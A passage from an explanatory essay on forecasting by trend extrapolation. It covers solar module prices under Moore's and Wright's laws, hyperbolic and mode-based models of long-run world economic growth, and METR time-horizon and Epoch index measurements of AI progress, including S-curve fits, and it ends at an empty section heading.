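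Their formula and rounded parameters also give a median forecast for 2025 of about $0.25 per watt in 2013 dollars. The 68 per cent range is $0.11 to $0.56, and the 95 per cent range is $0.05 to about $1.27.

At the end of 2025 the actual price was about $0.09, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*, an article on the solar industry's annual technology roadmap. Adjusted for US inflation since 2013, that is roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars, little more than a quarter of the median. The price fell by an average of nearly 20 per cent a year, about twice the expected rate. Under the model, the chance of a price that low or lower was about 5 or 6 per cent. It was inside the 95 per cent range but well outside the 68 per cent range.

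The comparison is inexact because the sources use different price data. Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices from market research firms. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) extends their series with benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe, and the industry roadmap has its own figures. More importantly, prices can fall without an equal fall in costs. PV Tech attributes the steep price falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, and reports that prices had stabilised and even risen slightly by the end of 2025. Some of the fall may therefore reflect lower profits for manufacturers rather than better technology. But even a sustainable price 50% higher than the observed one would be less than half the forecast median.

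One technology can't show whether the ranges are too narrow, because two or three of the 53 technologies should end up this far below their medians even if the ranges are right. Solar does help distinguish the two models, though. A forecaster who trusted a fixed trend fitted to prices up to 2013 would expect solar modules to become several times more expensive as they returned to that trend. The random walk starts again from the new price. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) expect the costs of solar power to keep falling until 2035, though more slowly than before. They write that rising commodity prices and changes in trade may push installed costs up in the near term, but they don't foresee anything like a return to the old trend.

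### Wright's law

Moore's law has time doing all the work. Wright's law puts production in its place. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubled. If *y* is the logarithm of unit cost and *x* the logarithm of cumulative production,

*y* = *y*₀ + ω*x*

with a negative ω. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2^ω, so an ω of −0.38 means a fall of 23 per cent per doubling. That was the figure for solar modules in the data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. PV Tech gives 26 per cent for the longer period from 1976 to 2025.

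Moore's law and Wright's law lead to the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate, because cumulative production then grows exponentially too. Their forecasts differ when investment falls. Consider an industry whose output has long grown by 25 per cent a year, so that its cumulative production equals four years of current output. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 23 per cent, costs have been falling by about 8 per cent a year, and ten more years of growth would reduce them by 57 per cent. Now suppose that investment collapses and yearly output halves and stays there. Cumulative production then grows by a factor of 2.25 over the ten years instead of 9.3, so Wright's law forecasts that costs will fall by only about 26 per cent, while Moore's law still forecasts 57 per cent.

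Lafond and colleagues added chance to Wright's law in the same way that Farmer and Lafond had added it to Moore's:

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = ω · [*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)] + η(*t*)

The shocks η(*t*) are permanent, so costs have no tendency to return to an old learning curve. The expected squared forecast error again comes from future shocks and from error in the estimated slope. If production grows at a constant rate, the formula is the same as before, (τ + τ²/*m*) times the variance of the shocks. If past production has fluctuated a lot, the slope is easier to estimate and the forecasts should improve.

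They tested this on 51 of the 53 technologies, again with six years of data per forecast. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though the test used actual future production, which no real forecaster would know. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

The reason is that cumulative production is very smooth. A bad year for sales hardly changes the total of everything ever made. Lafond and colleagues worked out that if the logarithm of production grows by *g* a year with volatility σ, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately

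σ · √tanh(*g*/2)

For a growth rate of 0.10, this is less than a quarter of σ. In their data, magnesium production fluctuated by 0.63 a year on the log scale, and cumulative production by 0.21. Their derivation assumes normally distributed shocks; *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) extends it to shocks of any distribution.

Earlier comparisons differed on how much production data improves forecasts. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior, but a later test by Farmer, Trancik and others found that the two laws performed similarly. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes both laws as widely used.

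These tests are of limited use for judging whether a fall in funding would slow progress, in AI or elsewhere. They come mostly from technologies whose production kept growing, which is when the two laws agree. They also don't show that production lowers cost, because lower prices raise demand, and research spending can improve a technology before much of it has been made. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, for example, the cost of milk fell by about 2 per cent a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7 per cent a year. Wright's law would then imply that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 83 per cent, so something other than accumulated output was probably responsible for most of the improvement.

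Solar manufacturing now offers a partial test of Wright's law. Module shipments were flat at 706 gigawatts in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*, and Dardour and colleagues say that investment in clean-technology manufacturing has roughly halved since its 2023 peak. The law implies that costs will fall more slowly from this point. The industry also expects this, but a maturing technology and the end of a price war would also slow the decline.

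*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tests whether global or national production better predicts renewable energy costs, using a version of stochastic Wright's law for each. It scores the whole forecast distribution, which penalizes ranges that are too wide as well as inaccurate medians. The global version did better at every horizon except one year. The national version overestimated the uncertainty and predicted that costs in different countries would diverge. If learning does cross borders, a cut in one country's investment slows progress only to the extent that it reduces world production.

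### Missing failures and rare shocks

Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to publish a cost series for a product that succeeded. A technology abandoned after three years leaves almost no record to test. Lafond and colleagues warn that this strongly biases the sample.

Farmer and Lafond's selection of 53 out of 66 technologies adds to the problem. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 per cent a year over its 20-year record. They made this selection using the full records, which a forecaster halfway through would not have had. The ranges therefore apply to a technology that will improve over the long run, and someone who is unsure of that needs to add a separate probability that it won't. Expert judgement is not obviously a better guide, since Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American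 nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Neither law includes a ceiling or a rising growth rate, though David Roodman has modeled a rising rate by adding shocks to a hyperbola for the world economy. Both laws also leave out breaks, which are changes in the average rate. But the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured include the effect of breaks in their data, so the ranges fitted to those errors cover breaks of ordinary size.

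Very large shocks are harder to allow for, because the model draws its shocks from a normal distribution. In the worked example, a year four standard deviations below average would nearly halve performance per dollar. The chance of such a year is about 1 in 30,000 under the normal distribution, but about 1 in 300 under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of such fat tails in their forecast errors. When they simulated fat-tailed shocks, the errors grew mostly at short horizons, because ordinary shocks make up most of the total over many years.

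But a record of 15 or 20 years will seldom contain an event that happens once in 300 years. Their main test is also a weak check on this point, because it estimates each technology's volatility from only five changes, so the curve they compare the errors with already has fat tails. The middle of a forecast range is therefore more reliable than its edges, and the 5 per cent chance of more expensive solar modules in 2030 was one of the less reliable numbers in the forecast.

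## Growth of the world economy since prehistory

Records of world population and output go back much further than those of any single technology, and they are the main evidence for hyperbolic growth. Researchers have been extrapolating from these records since at least 1960, and the date in the most famous forecast has now passed.

That forecast came from Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they took 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They fitted this curve:

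*N*(*t*) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The curve reaches infinity at *t* = 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday (IBTimes UK, *End of the World Today?*, 2026). It is almost exactly the hyperbola with *p* = 2 in the growth family d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*^*p*. The three argued that a larger population can grow faster than a smaller one because people communicate and cooperate.

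| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

Actual population stayed slightly above the formula until about 1993 and has been below it ever since. For the 1970s and 1980s, the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections. But the growth rates diverged earlier. The formula's yearly growth rate is roughly 99 per cent divided by the number of years left, which passes 2.1 per cent around 1980 and 10 per cent around 2017. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved. (Other figures put the peak at about 2.3 per cent in 1963.) Because population had run ahead of the formula during the 1960s, the formula took more than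 a decade to catch up. Someone who checked only the population total would have trusted the formula until the 1990s, well after growth had stopped accelerating.

The fit failed because people began to have fewer children. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, population had surged because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents had more of them. Once more children survived, families became smaller, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

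### Kremer on people and ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the hyperbola based on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when output per person rises above subsistence, population grows until output per person falls back to that level. The second is that every person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea at the same time without using it up.

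Let *A* be the level of technology, *N* the population and *A* · *N*^α the output, where α is below 1 because land is fixed and extra workers add less and less. If output per person stays at a subsistence level *c*, then

*N* = (*A*/*c*)^(1/(1−α))

so better technology shows up as more people and not as richer people. If technology grows at a rate *g* · *N*, population must grow at the rate *g* · *N*/(1 − α). Twice as many people therefore means twice the growth rate, which is *p* = 2 again.

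Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He checked whether population grew faster between estimates when it was larger, instead of fitting a curve to the dates. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that Kremer found the growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, in data up to 1960. That makes *p* about 2.2. The cut-off matters because fertility fell worldwide just afterwards.

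His other test used geography. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off five populations from one another, in Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with the most people should have ended up with the most advanced technology. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that the regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain that part of the ranking without any effect of population on ideas. The test is evidence that isolation and small populations slow invention, but it is of little use for estimating the exact value of *p*.

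### Hanson's growth modes

The same history can look like a few long stretches of steady growth with jumps between them. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of world output into three exponential "modes", which he called hunting, farming and industry. A version from May 2000 gives these figures:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
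|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output has never doubled every 6.3 years. The figure comes from the way Hanson joined the modes. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

A large *a* makes the new mode take over abruptly, while an *a* close to zero makes the two modes blend for a long time as the growth rate rises slowly. His best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it has *a* = 0.094, which means the industrial transition was only about half complete in 2020 and growth should still be speeding up.

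World economic growth has not sped up. With these settings, the model predicts that world output would double in about 13 years from 2000, but by Roodman's figures it took 19. Hanson's data include an allowance for better products. Making the same allowance here would cut the actual time to about 16 years, which is still longer than predicted. An alternative version of the model, which adds up four exponentials, partly avoids this problem because its industrial mode doubles every 15 years. However, it needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to cover the period from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson found no natural interpretation for that mode.

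Both versions missed the data by less than 2 per cent on average, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. We should expect a closer fit, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. Hanson ran a more informative test by refitting both versions to data up to 1900 and forecasting the following century. Output actually grew by a factor of 37. The four exponentials gave 35, while the version he preferred gave 22, because it put the industrial transition in 2060. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

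Hanson assumed that the speed-up to the next growth mode would resemble earlier ones. Each mode had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before, so the next would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range is based on three speed-ups, only two of which come from economic history. The third is the change from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the spread of human hunters. The date of the next mode is even less certain. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as the last, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, whereas other assumptions give dates from 2067 to 2120. In the final abstract, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

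Hanson explains the jumps by suggesting that the economy as a whole may be unable to move to a faster mode until it reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Until then, the faster mode can exist as a small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. His example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

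If each new mode arrived sooner and grew faster than the last, the sequence would approximate a hyperbola over the very long run. But smooth acceleration implies that the growth rate should already be rising, while a sequence of modes allows long periods of steady growth followed by a change that the earlier growth rate gives little warning of. Steady growth since the mid-twentieth century is therefore a problem for the hyperbola but not for the general idea of modes.

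### Roodman's model with random shocks

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that could show how surprising each part of the record was. Most people who had fitted curves to the long record drew a line through it and treated the leftover errors as noise. Roodman built the noise into the process of growth:

d*Y* = (*s* · *Y*^(1+*B*) + δ · *Y*) d*t* + σ · √(*Y* · *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

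*Y* is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the first term, *s* measures how much of that output goes back into producing more, and *B* measures the feedback from the size of the economy to its growth rate. The δ term represents steady decay if it is negative and steady growth if it is positive. In the last term, d*W* is a new random shock at every instant, and σ sets its strength.

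Without shocks, the growth rate is *s* · *Y*^*B* + δ. Leaving out δ as well gives the growth family with *p* = 1 + *B*. When *B* is positive, a shock has a larger lasting effect than in a random walk with drift. A plague that halves output also slows the growth that follows, and a lucky invention makes all later ones come sooner.

Roodman chose the form of the last term because it lets him calculate the probabilities exactly. Replacing *Y* with *Y*^(−*B*) turns the equation into a process that financial economists already use, in which an infinite *Y* corresponds to a value of zero. But with his estimate of *B*, this form makes yearly percentage shocks about 20 times as large in 2019 as in 10,000 BCE, whether or not they actually were. He acknowledges that the model may misjudge how random history was.

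Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Annual world output starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or $400 for each of 4 million people, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Most of the early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Roodman gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he used one observation per decade, plus 2019, so that short-term ups and downs would not obscure the long-term pattern.

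The estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If output doubles, the part of growth that comes from feedback increases by about 46 per cent. Starting from the level of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years at 95 per cent confidence. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that shocks would make the explosion possible rather than almost certain. His probability assumes that the equation is right, and the forecast is far more likely to fail because the equation is wrong.

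He also fitted the model to other versions of the data:

| Data | Estimated *B* | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient values lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient values raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
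| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |

Roodman gives the last row too little attention. The predicted explosion was 31 years away with data up to 2000 and still 28 years away with data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data made the predicted date 16 years later. When he fitted the model to population alone, the median date was 2175, more than a century later than for output.

### How well earlier data predicted later data

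Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and the actual series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This fit is less impressive than it looks because he had chosen the parameters using the same series. The simulations also differ widely in when output becomes infinite. In one of the first 20 that he plotted, this happens by 3000 BCE, and in others output is still finite in 5000 CE.

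In a stricter test, he hindcast output for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019 and checked where each observation fell in the forecast range. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the range, with no pattern from one date to the next. Instead, three consecutive observations, for 1820, 1870 and 1913, were above the 90th percentile. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast from data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was high even though the model had been fitted to data that included the earlier rise. All four observations since 1990 were low in their forecast ranges.

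These errors have a clear pattern. Growth rose faster during the Industrial Revolution than a smooth feedback can explain, and recent growth has not accelerated as the feedback implies. The test is good evidence against forecasting with this equation, but it doesn't settle whether some form of feedback operated through most of history.

Roodman reads the 2047 result as a sign of instability, not as a literal prediction. He takes the infinite value to mean that the model leaves out something that becomes important at high growth rates. For example, innovations take time to spread, people change how much they invest as circumstances change, and natural resources can run down. In a separate simulation without random shocks, he let economic activity deplete resources that otherwise slowly renew themselves. Output took off as before, but resources then collapsed, which brought output down too.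 He concludes that the human economy tends to diverge from any steady path, either upwards or downwards.

His case for instability also draws on theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, as building a copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples to four units. That allows four times as much investment in the next generation, so each input rises from two units to six and output grows ninefold, to 36. The usual textbook models avoid this acceleration by assuming steady growth, with technology and labour growing at fixed rates whatever happens to output.

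### Ancient estimates and the Industrial Revolution

No one measured world output in 5000 BCE or in 1500. Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because authors have mostly copied or adjusted one another's figures. Roodman filled gaps in the income data before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death.

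The figures for earlier periods are worse. For the hunting mode, Hanson relied on Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Roodman found that the area and population density stated in Weiss's paper give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. Hanson calls the data on the hunting and early farming eras pretty poor in *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

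Roodman tests the effect of errors in the ancient data by shifting all the old values in the same direction. A shared bias would barely change his result, but the test doesn't cover the case where some estimates are too high and others too low, which would alter the pattern of growth over time. That pattern depends heavily on which period is used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates from separate periods and gets very different dates for when output would become infinite. Data from 1 to 500 CE give a date between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 give about 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 give the late twentieth century.

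The researcher Ben Garfinkel questions whether the record shows continuous acceleration. As Davidson describes his view, the growth rate may have risen in one slow step around the Industrial Revolution, perhaps with another around the start of farming, and new ideas were not the main driver of growth before industrialization. The rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 fits this view as well as it fits a hyperbola. If Garfinkel is right, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from one event, and extending the curve assumes that this event reflects a general pattern.

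Commenting on Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal argument. He still defended modeling chance explicitly, because adding an unexplained error term can make any curve fit, whereas the failures of his own model were at least visible. Davidson thinks that feedback probably played an important part in growth before 1900, but that the Industrial Revolution also involved structural changes. He adds that viewing past growth as a series of step changes doesn't rule out another, since supporters of that view would need to explain why there have been two steps but can't be a third.

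### Falling fertility and the possible role of AI

Income per person in the richest and most technologically advanced countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. This evidence is much better than anything from the ancient world, and it covers the period most like the present. Extending the trend to 2100 gives a forecast without explosive growth.

Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, replies that falling fertility explains why growth stopped accelerating. In Kremer's mechanism, ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. From about 1880, parents in the leading economies had fewer children even as incomes rose. Ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Without population growth to complete the loop, the returns on capital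 and technology were too low to keep growth accelerating. On this account, recent data show when the hyperbolic models stop applying, but are not evidence against them for earlier periods.

The explanation fits the broad timing and accounts for the failure of von Foerster's forecast. But it came after the slowdown, so the slowdown can't serve as a test of it. It also implies that the older forecasts apply only while higher output leads to more people, because they were fitted to centuries in which it did.

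If AI could stand in for people in both production and research, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, it would replace population growth and close the loop again. Davidson argues that we should then expect growth to accelerate by default, as it did before 1880. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and judges it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. The historical record is evidence of what a closed loop might do, but the claim that AI can close it needs separate evidence.

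The Foundation for American Innovation objects that in models of explosive growth, a small change in one uncertain number can reverse the forecast. If doubling capital slightly less than doubles output, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates toward infinity. The objection is strongest against models in which machines alone drive growth. When output also improves technology, the combined returns can be well above the level needed for explosive growth, as in Roodman's example of the four inputs. Davidson raises the same objection to steady growth, because most models that explain technology produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value.

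He thinks the models that best explain the past century are those in which ideas get harder to find, and the number of researchers has grown just enough to offset this. He is about 75 per cent confident that population growth ultimately explains the steady rise in incomes. Roodman is more doubtful, because population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a fairly constant rate.

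In the most comprehensive survey of economic experts that Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. The average forecast was 2.1 per cent. The survey showed the experts only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI. If AI does not replace human researchers, Davidson's preferred models predict slower growth than the experts did. As population growth slows, the number of researchers also grows more slowly, and incomes then rise more and more slowly.

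## Which curve fits the progress of AI

The record of AI progress is much shorter than the record of economic growth. Most forecasts rely on two series: METR's time horizon, which goes back to 2019, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### METR's time horizon

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted this curve:

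probability of success = σ(*β* · (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The number *β* sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. Fitting a straight line to log *h* against the models' release dates gives the doubling time of *h*.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

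| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to find the model's limit. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the successor to Opus 4.6, at 16 hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was using.

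On 20 November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

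The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Newsroom America gives about four months.

METR's estimates of time horizons are less certain than its estimates of how quickly they double. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then raised it to about 3 hours 34 minutes in its January revision, which used more tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because multiplying all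 horizons by the same number does not change the slope of the trend on a logarithmic scale. The slope could be biased if METR tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people, since the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### Index points and hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The index can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that results from other models link the benchmarks. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026.

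The frontier on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly in a straight line. This may be the same progress that METR describes as exponential. In METR's formula, a model's success depends on the logarithm of its time horizon, log *h*, which plays the same role as ability in Epoch's index. Epoch reports ability directly, while METR converts log *h* back into hours, which turns a straight line into an exponential.

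Neither unit is uniquely correct. Hours are easier to interpret, but each doubling of task length may not be an equal step in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using the data to estimate how human time converts into difficulty instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

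Frontier models passed through most of the easy stretch between early 2023 and early 2025. The stretch since then has been harder, but their progress measured in hours has not slowed, so it would look like an acceleration if measured by difficulty.

The required success rate also matters. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80 per cent horizon grew by only 1.4. The intervals are too wide to draw a firm conclusion from two models, but forecasts of when AI can do month-long projects reliably should not simply use the growth rate of the 50 per cent horizon.

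### Why the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to find early

An exponential trend in any of these units could turn out to be the first part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic:

*x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*K* is the ceiling and *t*₀ is the inflection point, where *x* has reached half the ceiling and its absolute gains are largest. The growth rate is *r* · (1 − *x*/*K*). At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be without one. Far below the ceiling the formula is almost exactly

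*x*(*t*) ≈ *K* · e^(−*r* · *t*₀) · e^(*r* · *t*)

so the data reveal *r* and the product *K* · e^(−*r* · *t*₀), but not *K* and *t*₀ separately. A low ceiling that is near and a high ceiling that is far away give the same early curve.

Suppose a model's horizon is one hour today and *r* corresponds to a doubling every four months.

| Months from now | Ceiling of 20 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours | No ceiling |
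|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 16 |
| 24 | 15.4 | 48.7 | 64 |

At its inflection point, a logistic curve is about half as high as the exponential it initially followed. METR's intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 extend by roughly a factor of two in each direction. A single measurement with that much uncertainty could not reveal a ceiling before the inflection point, and several measurements would help only to the extent that their errors were independent.

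### The Wharton paper

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the inflection may already have happened. The researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They found an inflection on 6 June 2025, while METR had also tried an S-curve and found one far in the future.

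The answers differ partly because the teams fitted their curves to different quantities. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple S-curve to the horizon itself. A curve that puts a 5-second horizon at 50 seconds is then off by only 45 seconds, whereas a 10 per cent error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models, and the exponential growth before 2024 has little influence on it.

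They also built a more detailed model, in which the horizon is the product of two technologies:

*h* = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*))

Here *d* is the release date, *b* is the ability of the base model and *r* is the contribution of training it to reason step by step, which is zero for models without such training. The gammas are constants that set the size of each part. Ge and colleagues tried logistic curves, exponentials and flexible splines (short pieces of polynomial joined together) for *b* and *r*. The mean squared error was 204 for the logistic version, 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials, compared with 340 for METR's single exponential.

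These scores are weaker evidence about the shape of progress than they seem. The exponential version includes METR's curve as a limiting case, since it becomes a single exponential as γ₂ approaches zero. It could not have scored worse than METR's curve if both had been fitted to minimise the same error. But Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' success on individual tasks and scored it on the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it.

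In the logistic version, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues proved that when several technologies each follow a logistic curve, their effects multiply, and their inflections are evenly spaced, the product grows exponentially before the first inflection. Between the first and last inflections, the logarithm of the product is roughly a downward-opening parabola, so the growth rate falls steadily as one technology after another matures. After the last, the product levels off. New technologies can postpone this plateau indefinitely if they arrive often enough. The model therefore assumes that progress will plateau without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and the data do not show whether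 one is coming.

The authors say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### How the plateau forecast has done

The simple S-curve has failed because newer models have passed its ceiling. The curve has its inflection in June 2025, and its ceiling is twice its height at that point. METR's time horizons at the time were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR's later task set gives higher values, and adjusting by the change in GPT-5's score would raise the ceiling to about five hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, though the lower end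 of its confidence interval is close to five, and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

The two-part model is harder to test with those results because it forecast nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until July. Both forecasts were probably too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's revised score gives about six and a half hours in February 2026, which is roughly half of Claude Opus 4.6's score but still within the interval around it. The two forecasts diverge after July, and METR found no general plateau in its November assessment. But only a few months had passed since the predicted turning point, and the models were near or beyond the range that METR's older tasks could measure, so a gentle slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

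### Alexander's rule for how long trends last

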